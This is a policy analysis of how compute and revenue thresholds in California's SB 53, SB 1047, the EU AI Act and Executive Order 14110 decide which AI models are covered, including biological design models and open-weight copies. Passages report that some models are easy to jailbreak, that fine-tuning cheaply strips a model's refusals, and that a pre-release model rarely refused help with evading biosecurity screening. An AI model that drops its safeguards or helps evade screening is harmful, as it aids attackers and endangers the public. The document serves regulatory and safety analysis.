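On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and some with far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Some of the strongest models in the world were therefore trained with too little compute to count as "frontier models" under SB 53, whose definition New York and Illinois copied.

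This weakens the premise that few models below the threshold could cause a listed catastrophe. It weakens the early-warning argument more, because that argument depends on each danger appearing first in a covered model. If a new ability first appears in a model below the threshold, the law gives regulators no warning. Anthropic may test such a model carefully and publish the results, but SB 53 doesn't require it to, because a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models.

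### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's line of 10^25 by May 2026. Far fewer have passed the American line of 10^26. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. If past trends continued, about 30 models would be above it by the start of 2027.

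Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* contradicts these figures. It claims that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim can't be right if Epoch's estimates are roughly correct, because a model at 10^25 is only one order of magnitude below the threshold. Grok-3 had probably crossed the threshold seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The article also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, yet a company is covered only if it has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26.

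Epoch's projection may be too high. It extrapolates from earlier models, and Anthropic has evidently advanced without following that trend in most of its releases. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it isn't low because McCandlish left out a stage. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26. Most likely, several models are above the American threshold and some similarly capable models are below it.

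### Why outsiders can't check who is covered

Most leading developers keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that researchers have to estimate it indirectly and can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. If the error can be that large in either direction, a model estimated at 3 × 10^26 could have used anywhere from 10^25, the EU's threshold, to 9 × 10^27, ninety times the American threshold. About half the models in Ritchie's chart have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

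Epoch prefers to calculate compute from a model's parameters and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When a developer discloses none of these, Epoch estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. This method assumes that the relationship between compute and ability is stable, which is now in doubt. It would overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model, and so could count the model as covered when it isn't.

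SB 53 doesn't close the gap, because under the text in AGORA, a developer's public report on a new model doesn't have to state the training compute. A published report therefore doesn't prove that the law covers the model. A company without a separate report may still be complying, since the law lets it put the required facts in the longer safety document that it publishes anyway.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that she also said none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and understood her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant training compute, Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 suggests she was wrong, but neither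 she nor Epoch could be sure without xAI's records.

### Better algorithms

Better model designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. Reason Foundation gives a figure of one doubling in efficiency every 16 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That rate is based on past progress, and there are signs that progress is now faster.

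In November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same set of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Part of the speedup could come from bigger training runs, since loss also falls with compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the wider acceleration. McCandlish likewise attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms, and expects the pace to rise as AI does more of the research.

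In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as faster than for any other transformative technology in history. This much larger figure tracks the price of using a model, not the number of operations needed to train one. That price falls when chips get cheaper, when companies run smaller models or when competition cuts their profits. If a chip's price halves and a new method needs a third of the operations, the cost of training falls sixfold but the compute falls only threefold, and only the fall in compute affects a law with a compute threshold.

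A threshold based on loss would at least register a better algorithm, which a count of operations can't do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and being scored. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

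SB 53 counts the compute used in that later stage, so the example is a problem for Heim and Koessler's preference for counting only pre-training, but not for the law as written. A legal limit on loss would also need a test that all developers could use, but OpenAI measured its models on private code that its competitors don't have.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Because the student learns from the teacher's answers, it can skip much of the computation that went into training the teacher.

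A student model's training compute can be well below the thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a student with 10^11 parameters from scratch on 10^12 tokens written by the teacher. The training takes roughly 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations. If the teacher has 10^12 parameters, writing those tokens takes about another 2 × 10^24, which the EU would count if the developer generated the text itself. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU's threshold and less than a thirtieth of the American one. This excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

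The student model won't necessarily inherit all of the teacher's abilities, and developers seldom disclose whose outputs they have used. That makes it hard to estimate how much distillation lowers the compute needed each year, as Reason Foundation does for algorithms. Distillation is less of a problem for the early-warning argument, because the student needs a teacher that already has the ability. If that teacher was above the threshold, its developer should have looked for the danger first. Distillation then shortens the time between that first assessment and the appearance of small models with the same ability.

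### Computation when the model is used

A trained model often does better when it can reason for longer, try several approaches or check its own work. OpenAI's o3 reasons at length before answering, so some of its 22-point lead over GPT-4o probably comes from this extra computation rather than from training.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. When a browser's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code can become public before the update reaches users. The model worked backwards from these fixes to find the flaws and wrote attacks that exploited them. A law based only on training compute treats the model the same whether a user spends ten cents or $1,000 on running it.

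Adding this computation to the legal total wouldn't help much. Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters writes ten million tokens while working on one attack. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one fifty-millionth of 10^26. That much computation could greatly help the attack without affecting whether the law covers the model. Counting all customers' use of the model would give a much larger total, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. It would be better for evaluators to give models ample time and computation in dangerous-capability tests, so that the results reflect what a determined attacker could do.

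### How far behind the open models are

Once a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments can use the time before an open-weight model matches it to strengthen their defences. The Firefox result suggests that little of that time may be left for some kinds of hacking, since an open-weight model can already attack software with more than 200 million users.

But to measure how far the open model lags behind closed ones, testers would also have to give the same tasks to a series of older closed models and find the earliest one that succeeded. The lag on general benchmarks is a poor substitute, because a model could be a year behind in mathematics and only a few months behind in finding software flaws, or the reverse. Its lag in biology could differ from both.

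A model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's threshold, although tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety training.) A weaker model that helps anyone who asks may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses, and training compute doesn't show how often a model will refuse.

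### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and it has a dangerous ability. Better methods then reduce the compute needed for the same ability by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer needs

5 × 10^26 ÷ g^t

operations. This reaches 10^26 when g^t = 5, which is after t = ln 5 / ln g years. For a threshold of 10^25, the compute has to fall fiftyfold, so the time is ln 50 / ln g.

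| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Years until a model below 10^26 can match it | Years until a model below 10^25 can |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 (efficiency doubles every 16 months) | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

At the historical rate, a legislature that meets every year has ample time to respond. At g = 10, a model below the American threshold could match the dangerous one in about eight months. These are estimates of when a match becomes possible, and a developer would still have to build the model. But a company with better private methods than its rivals could match it sooner. If AI speeds up the research, g will rise and all the times in the table will be too long.

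According to IT之家, Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. Going by the table, that reduction would add about 4.4 years at the historical rate, two years at g = 3, but only one year at g = 10. McCandlish expects the change to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most other developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check that comparison, but a company isn't making the usual self-interested argument when it asks for a rule likely to burden it more than its rivals.

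### Harmless models that cross the line

A fixed threshold can also cover models that add little danger. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose a company trains a general assistant with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the training compute for each new version grows at the same pace. The assistant will cross 10^26 operations after ln 5 / ln 3.3 years, or about 16 months. That version may be better than today's, but releasing it adds little danger if people can already download models that do everything it does.

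Real training budgets won't all grow at that rate, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. But the number of models above the threshold should still rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of similar "scope creep" under SB 53.

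Raising the compute threshold would miss more dangerous models, while lowering it would cover more harmless ones. Anthropic's proposal reduces this trade-off by lowering the threshold only for large developers, who can afford the assessments. It would not address dangerous models from small companies, or specialised models of any size.

### Who can move the line

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can update them, just as they update tax bands. In 2025 Newsom's expert group still thought that training compute might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to cover, according to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive. Whether updating is enough depends on who can change the thresholds, how quickly they can do it, and whether they can raise them, lower them or both.

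The EU has the strongest mechanism in force. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation through a delegated act, a binding rule that it adopts under powers in the AI Act. Either Parliament or the member states can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can add other benchmarks and indicators the same way. It can also designate a single dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

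SB 1047's yearly rulemaking, due to begin by January 2027, would have given California a similar power. The Government Operations Agency's rules would have needed approval from a new Board of Frontier Models, but not another vote by the legislature (official digest, reproduced by LegiPlex). If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to the text in AGORA.

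The agency's power to lower the compute threshold would have done little to catch efficient models, because it couldn't also have lowered the bill's other threshold, the $100 million training cost. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 would cost about $7 million. Even at several times that price, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have brought in almost no additional models. The FRONTIER Act is similarly one-sided, because officials could raise its threshold but not lower it.

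Only the legislature can change SB 53's definition of "frontier model". The Department of Technology must consider whether the definition still describes models at the frontier of AI development, and its first advisory review is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of agency reports, showed nothing filed as of August 2026. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are strong evidence that the definition no longer describes the frontier.

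The statute also gives the department reasons to keep a compute threshold. Its criteria favour definitions that are simple and that developers can apply early, and a definition based on dangerous abilities would do badly on both. The department must also align with any federal definition that fits the statute's purposes. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act with a 10^26 threshold, California would have a reason to keep that figure even if its own evidence supported a lower one.

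Another state body, the Government Operations Agency, has already published recommendations, in a report that Newsom ordered in September and that came out on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main proposals, which include baseline standards for "all AI companies", independent testing from training through to deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The list gives no new compute figure. "All AI companies" could mean that the size test would be dropped, or only that every company the law already covers would have to meet the same standards. The first reading would put a ten-person firm under rules written for OpenAI. In their November report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also treat which companies to cover as a decision California still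 has to make.

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). But Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to make them urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A new definition passed in 2027 without such a vote would therefore apply from January 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect will by then take about 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the lower threshold Anthropic now proposes.

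## Specialised models and low-revenue developers outside the rules

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes for large developers, would still leave two gaps in SB 53. The law doesn't cover AI models that design proteins and genomes, even though biological weapons are on its hazard list. It also requires very little of a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but little revenue.

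### What biological design models do

A biological design model works much like a language model but learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of sentences. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute built with Stanford, Nvidia and other partners, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA by repeatedly predicting the next one. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, including in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1. It can also write new sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium, though the team checked those by computer, not in living cells. Other models do similar work with proteins, and researchers use both kinds to look for drugs, enzymes and gene therapies.

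These models are small by the standards of chat assistants. Brixi and colleagues put the training compute of the largest Evo 2 model at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the usual formula (6 × 40.3 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion tokens). They list ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice the result of the formula for its 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, presumably because the model trained on some of its data more than once. The British company Basecamp Research and partners including Nvidia developed the EDEN models. The largest has 28 billion parameters and trained on 9.7 trillion tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which works out to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula.

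| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU line (10^25) | Share of the American line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23% | 2.3% |
| EDEN, largest version | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16% | 1.6% |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2, 7-billion version | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The gap between biological models and the 10^26 threshold may close. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. If growth continues at that pace from Evo 2, released in February 2025, a biological model would reach 10^26 operations around the beginning of 2028. But the estimate is based on only 18 models, and Epoch's error range puts the date anywhere from 2027 to 2030. Models that only predict a property of a protein, such as its shape, use about a tenth as much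 compute, and their compute is growing more slowly.

SB 53 would probably not cover even a biological model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the law applies only to foundation models. Under the text in AGORA, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for "generality of output". Brixi and colleagues call Evo 2 a "biological foundation model", and a lawyer could argue that DNA from every branch of life is a broad data set. But a model that outputs only DNA would probably not meet the condition about output.

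The EU's rules also leave out specialised models, for a different reason. Evo 2 was trained with 22 times the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rough guide to general-purpose models, but it falls outside the guide because it generates neither language nor pictures. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP only if it is a general-purpose model. So neither the EU nor California could use its frontier rules against a genome model, even if tests showed it was dangerous.

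### What the experiments have found

How much this matters depends on whether such models can contribute to a catastrophe. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report on an experiment with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers asked two AI models for complete genomes, using a well-known natural bacteriophage as the example. The models produced about 700,000 designs. The researchers picked the 285 most promising, made the DNA and put it into bacteria, and 16 of the designs (about 6 per cent) yielded working viruses. Some attacked the bacteria more effectively than the natural virus did.

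Schneier, a security expert, calls the research "both exciting and terrifying". It shows that AI can write a whole working genome for a very simple virus. But these viruses don't infect people, the models had a natural template to imitate, and skilled scientists chose, built and tested the candidates. A success rate of 6 per cent would also be a serious obstacle for somebody working in secret, though not for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs safely.

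Evo 2's developers tried to limit its ability to model human viruses by excluding from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. In their own tests, the model's predictions about proteins from human viruses had no relation to laboratory results, and its attempts to generate such proteins were essentially random. Anyone can download the model, and the developers warned that further training might undo this protection.

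In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested that warning on the 7-billion-parameter version. They compared the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements, using a scale on which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The released model scored 0.034. After little more than a day of further training on a single advanced chip, it scored 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had filtered nothing out of its training data. The extra training used at most 10^20 operations, a millionth of the American threshold, so no realistic compute threshold could cover it.

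The filter was therefore weak, but it also held back rather little. A score of 0.164 is low, and Wei and colleagues say their findings do not show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat. Retraining also helped much less with viruses only distantly related to those in the new data. The team studied one family of models and worked entirely on computers, without making any virus.

*ViroBench* (Dong, 2026) points to the same limits in a broader comparison, which tested 66 DNA and RNA models on 18 kinds of viral task. The models did worse on viruses that were newer than their training data or only distantly related to it. The sequences a model rated most probable were also not reliably the ones that would work biologically. An attacker would therefore have to find out in a laboratory which designs work, and a regulator looking for a cheap screening test could not rely on the model's own probabilities,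 which are the easiest thing to measure. Wei and colleagues similarly found that a model's familiarity with a group of viruses was a poor guide to what else it could predict about them.

ViroBench also gives some evidence that size is the wrong thing to measure in this field. A lightweight model improved by 67.5 per cent after training on more varied data. If the choice of data matters that much, two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ widely in what they can do with viruses.

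These studies show that specialised models can produce working designs for simple viruses, that filtering data is a fragile safeguard, and that the models' skill with human viruses was modest when researchers measured it. None of them shows a specialised model enabling anyone to cause an epidemic, and none could have, because nobody would run that experiment.

### General models that operate the specialised ones

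A genome model only returns a string of letters, whereas a general model can explain laboratory work, plan a project and help a beginner find out what went wrong. As an agent, a general model can also run specialist software and interpret the results. If a dangerous project needs both kinds of model, safeguards on the general one could stop a beginner even though the specialised one is free to download.

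*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) similarly argues that the riskiest future systems "may simply link ordinary-looking steps", from searching the literature to design and troubleshooting, and that reviewers should examine the whole chain. The article is a commentary, not an experiment. If it is right, a two-stage rule targets the right systems, because the model that links the steps is likely to be a large general one.

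SB 53's hazard test can cover such a chain, because a general model that ran a protein-design program and guided its user through the remaining steps would have materially contributed to the harm.

Early access to a general model can also help outside evaluators find faults for the developer to fix. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable on biology benchmarks, though not a clear step beyond its predecessors. With the outer layer of safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix repaired a backup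 safeguard rather than a gap in the full system. OpenAI gave this access voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but doesn't require them to use any.

There are good arguments that covering only general models is not enough. An expert in virology doesn't need a chatbot to run a design program, so safeguards on the chatbot mostly stop people with less skill. An attacker might also use a general model with no working safeguards. And the danger of combining a general model with a specialised tool can grow after the general model has passed its assessment. Suppose a company tests an assistant in June, and in September a university publishes a much better protein-design tool that the assistant can operate. SB 53 requires the company to publish new risk summaries when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but not when somebody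 else releases a tool.

Some models fall between general and specialised. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that offers GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to vetted developers and US government partners. If a company makes such a model by fine-tuning a general one, SB 53 also counts the compute used in the original training run, so size would not keep the model outside the law. The company could still argue that a model tuned for biology is no longer "designed for generality of output". The statute doesn't settle this, and a developer would have a reason to prefer the reading that excludes its model.

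On present evidence, the heaviest duties should fall on general models, which can help many more people and can operate the specialised tools. Specialised models still warrant some duties, because their abilities are growing, most are free to download, and a few are much larger than the rest.

### The executive order's lower line for biology

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 dealt with the problem by setting a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The reports it required would have covered the company's plans, the security of the parameters and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but the order did not restrict the models themselves.

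Almost no models exceeded the lower threshold at first. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models soon after the order and identified one above the threshold, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which had used about six times the threshold amount of compute. Its developers were Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company, so an American reporting rule would have been hard to apply to them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

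The largest versions of ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN all took well over 10^23 operations to train. The order would still have missed some of them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's developers published their results, and its reporting duty applied to companies, whereas the Arc Institute is a non-profit. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, on which Wei and colleagues ran their tests, used about 9.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold.

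The special rule covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a larger gap. Galactica, a language model that Meta trained partly on biological databases, passed 10^23 operations but was not covered because most of its data was ordinary text. Epoch points out that a model trained with 10^25 operations could take in all 7 billion or so known protein sequences without being primarily biological. At roughly 300 tokens per protein, the sequences would total about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the roughly 10 trillion usually used to train a model of that size. Such a model might match or beat the smaller, purely biological models that had to report.

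A rule could avoid this by counting the amount of biological data instead of its share, or by asking whether the data include human viruses. But the work on Evo 2 suggests that others can cheaply put excluded data back. Trump and colleagues write that large collections of harmless genomes may also contribute to worrying abilities, so a list of forbidden organisms would not be enough.

None of the later texts restores the lower threshold for biological data. SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act all start at 10^26 operations and cover only general models, and the EU has no separate threshold for biological data. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, concerns cyber capabilities. California's yearly review is unlikely to fill the gap, because the statute directs the Department of Technology to consider whether "frontier model" still describes "foundation models at the frontier",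 a question that leaves out specialised models. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which covers models of any size, would make it even harder for states to fill the gap.

Reviving the 10^23 threshold would have drawbacks too. At 3.7-fold growth a year, a research group using a tenth of that compute in early 2024 could have crossed the threshold by the end of 2025, so by now it might cover many university projects that pose no danger. Officials would also struggle to check which developers had exceeded it, because only 163 of the 361 biological models in Epoch's data have a compute estimate. A threshold of 10^24 would currently cover the three largest models in the table above, and a duty to test and report would cost their developers little compared with training. The duty would reveal less about Evo 2, whose safety tests, data and parameters the Arc Institute has published, than about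 the largest ESM3, which Brixi and colleagues list as closed.

### Controls on DNA orders and early access

Someone has to turn a model's design into physical material. Many researchers order DNA from specialised manufacturers, which can check both the sequence and the customer before making anything. This check, called DNA-synthesis screening, works whether the design came from a large model, a small one or a textbook.

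Screening has a weak legal basis given its importance. A 2024 American framework, which grew out of Executive Order 14110, required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but it didn't bind private buyers with no federal money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Internationally, researchers were still pointing to a proposal for a common global baseline in July 2026 (Trump et al.).

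Trump and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in *Science* which found that AI protein-design tools could strain the screening software itself, and that the software's makers could strengthen it once they had a warning and something to test against. They use this to argue for an "embargo window", a period in which a developer holds back a worrying model while defenders prepare. The window would open when tests show a specific dangerous ability and close when the defensive work is done, for example when screening companies have updated their systems. They think the 30 days of early government access in the June executive order might be enough to patch software, but assessing a biological risk can take weeks or months.

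OpenAI's programme for GPT-Rosalind is a voluntary version of this idea. It depends on the company controlling who uses the model, which a developer cannot do after releasing a downloadable genome model.

Other researchers want several barriers at once. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an August article republished by the vaccine alliance Gavi, names AI models, DNA screening and outbreak surveillance as places to reduce the risk. In November the German science news service idw carried a similar call for layered safeguards in *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026). Better screening would weaken the case for regulating every biological model, but Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the research is outpacing regulation.

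### Laboratories with money but little revenue

The second gap involves general models that are large enough to be covered by SB 53 but whose developers have revenue below its $500 million threshold. These developers must provide the basic report and incident reports, but they don't have to assess a model for dangerous abilities or disclose the results of tests they choose to run.

Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI laboratory can afford. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model, it would be in the lighter tier. An investor's revenue counts towards the laboratory's only if the investor is an "affiliate", meaning that one company controls the other or the same owner controls both. A large technology company could therefore invest billions in a laboratory without controlling it, and the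 laboratory would stay below the revenue threshold.

Such a laboratory may not even have to produce the basic report, which is required only when a developer deploys a model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use or modification, so a company that keeps its best model in-house, perhaps to speed up its own research, has not deployed it. Only large developers have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The state therefore learns least about a company that has no revenue because it is working towards a very powerful system and has not yet released anything.

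The test also lags, because it counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that launches its first product in February 2027 and sells $2 billion worth by December stays in the lighter tier until January 2028.

The revenue floor spares small companies the cost of lawyers and safety staff, but a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations today already has substantial funds. If a full set of hazard tests cost $1 million, it would add about 1.4 per cent to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 for the chips alone. SB 1047's criterion, the cost of the training run, suited the purpose better.

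The FRONTIER Act's spending test, which applies regardless of how a company accounts for the money, brings in some laboratories with modest sales and very large budgets. But to count as a "large" developer under the bill, a company must also have more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing would still be in the bottom tier, where it would need no framework or audit, although the Commerce Secretary could suspend its model in an emergency. Requiring either high spending or high revenue, instead of both, would close this gap. Neither version would cover a biology company whose models are too small or too specialised to count as frontier models.

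### Four models under four rules

The table applies the Californian, European and revoked federal rules to four models, assuming that an American company releases each one in California and the EU. The two general models and the larger biological one use 5 × 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that would cost about $350 million, which is above the $100 million threshold in AGORA's text of SB 1047. Nobody has announced a biological model of that size, but including one shows where the generality test changes which rules apply.

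| Model | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | EU AI Act (in force) | EO 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General, 5 × 10^26, developer with $2 billion in revenue** | Covered, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Systemic-risk duties | Report to the government |
| **General, 5 × 10^26, developer with $20 million in revenue** | Covered in the same way | Basic report and incident reports, no risk assessment | Systemic-risk duties | Report to the government |
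| **Biological, 2 × 10^24 (about the size of Evo 2)** | Not covered: too small | Not covered: too small and not general | No general-purpose duties: not general | Report to the government |
| **Biological, 5 × 10^26** | Covered, because the bill had no generality test | Not covered: not general | No general-purpose duties: not general | Report to the government |

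## Open weights, modified copies and who answers for them

The comparison of four models assumed that each stays under the control of the company that trained it. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model, close an account, fix a weak safeguard or take the model offline. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot control what other people do with their copies.

Removing a model's safeguards is one of the cheapest changes to make. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, puts the cost for one advanced Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computation. The modified model can keep its knowledge and skills but stop refusing dangerous requests. A law on large models has to settle whether the original developer, the person who made the change, or nobody is responsible for the result.

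### How three texts divide responsibility

SB 1047 would have left most of the responsibility with the original developer. In the AGORA text, a "covered model derivative" is an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software or one of several kinds of altered copy. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to account for "post-training modifications" in its tests, including fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving the model new tools or data.

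Under SB 1047, someone who modified a model took over as its developer only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. Below $10 million, according to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a fine-tuner "has no obligations under the bill". At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million. If prices halve every two years, the same run would cost about $10 million by late 2026 and less after that, so people could eventually have made even very large modifications without taking on any duties.

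SB 53 has no term for a derivative. It adds up the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold. But under the text in AGORA, a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model, so when a firm downloads another developer's model, only the firm's own compute counts toward its total.

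Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, an outside party that modifies a model counts as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

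The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model that much must notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the new provider has to document only the modification.

If the original model's training compute is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that knows a very large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train can use up to 6.7 × 10^25 to modify it before becoming a provider, but if the firm can neither find out nor estimate that figure, its limit is twenty times lower. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore expose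 the firms that adapt its model to more duties.

### A downloaded model without its safeguards

Suppose a large American developer publishes the weights of a general model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A firm downloads the model, fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and puts the new version online. The fine-tuning takes one twenty-thousandth of the original compute and costs about $7,000 at 2024 prices.

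| | Original developer, before release | Original developer, after the change | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Test the model, including for dangerous modifications, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Reassess its precautions every year, undergo audits, report safety incidents | Nothing |
| **SB 53** | Publish a framework, a basic report and summaries of its risk assessments | Review the framework every year, report critical safety incidents it discovers | Nothing |
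| **EU AI Act** | Notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks | Keep assessing and mitigating, report serious incidents | Nothing, under the one-third criterion |

The firm has no obligations under any of the three, before or after the change, although criminal law and the law of negligence still apply to it. The three differ in how much the original developer had to consider such firms before publishing the weights.

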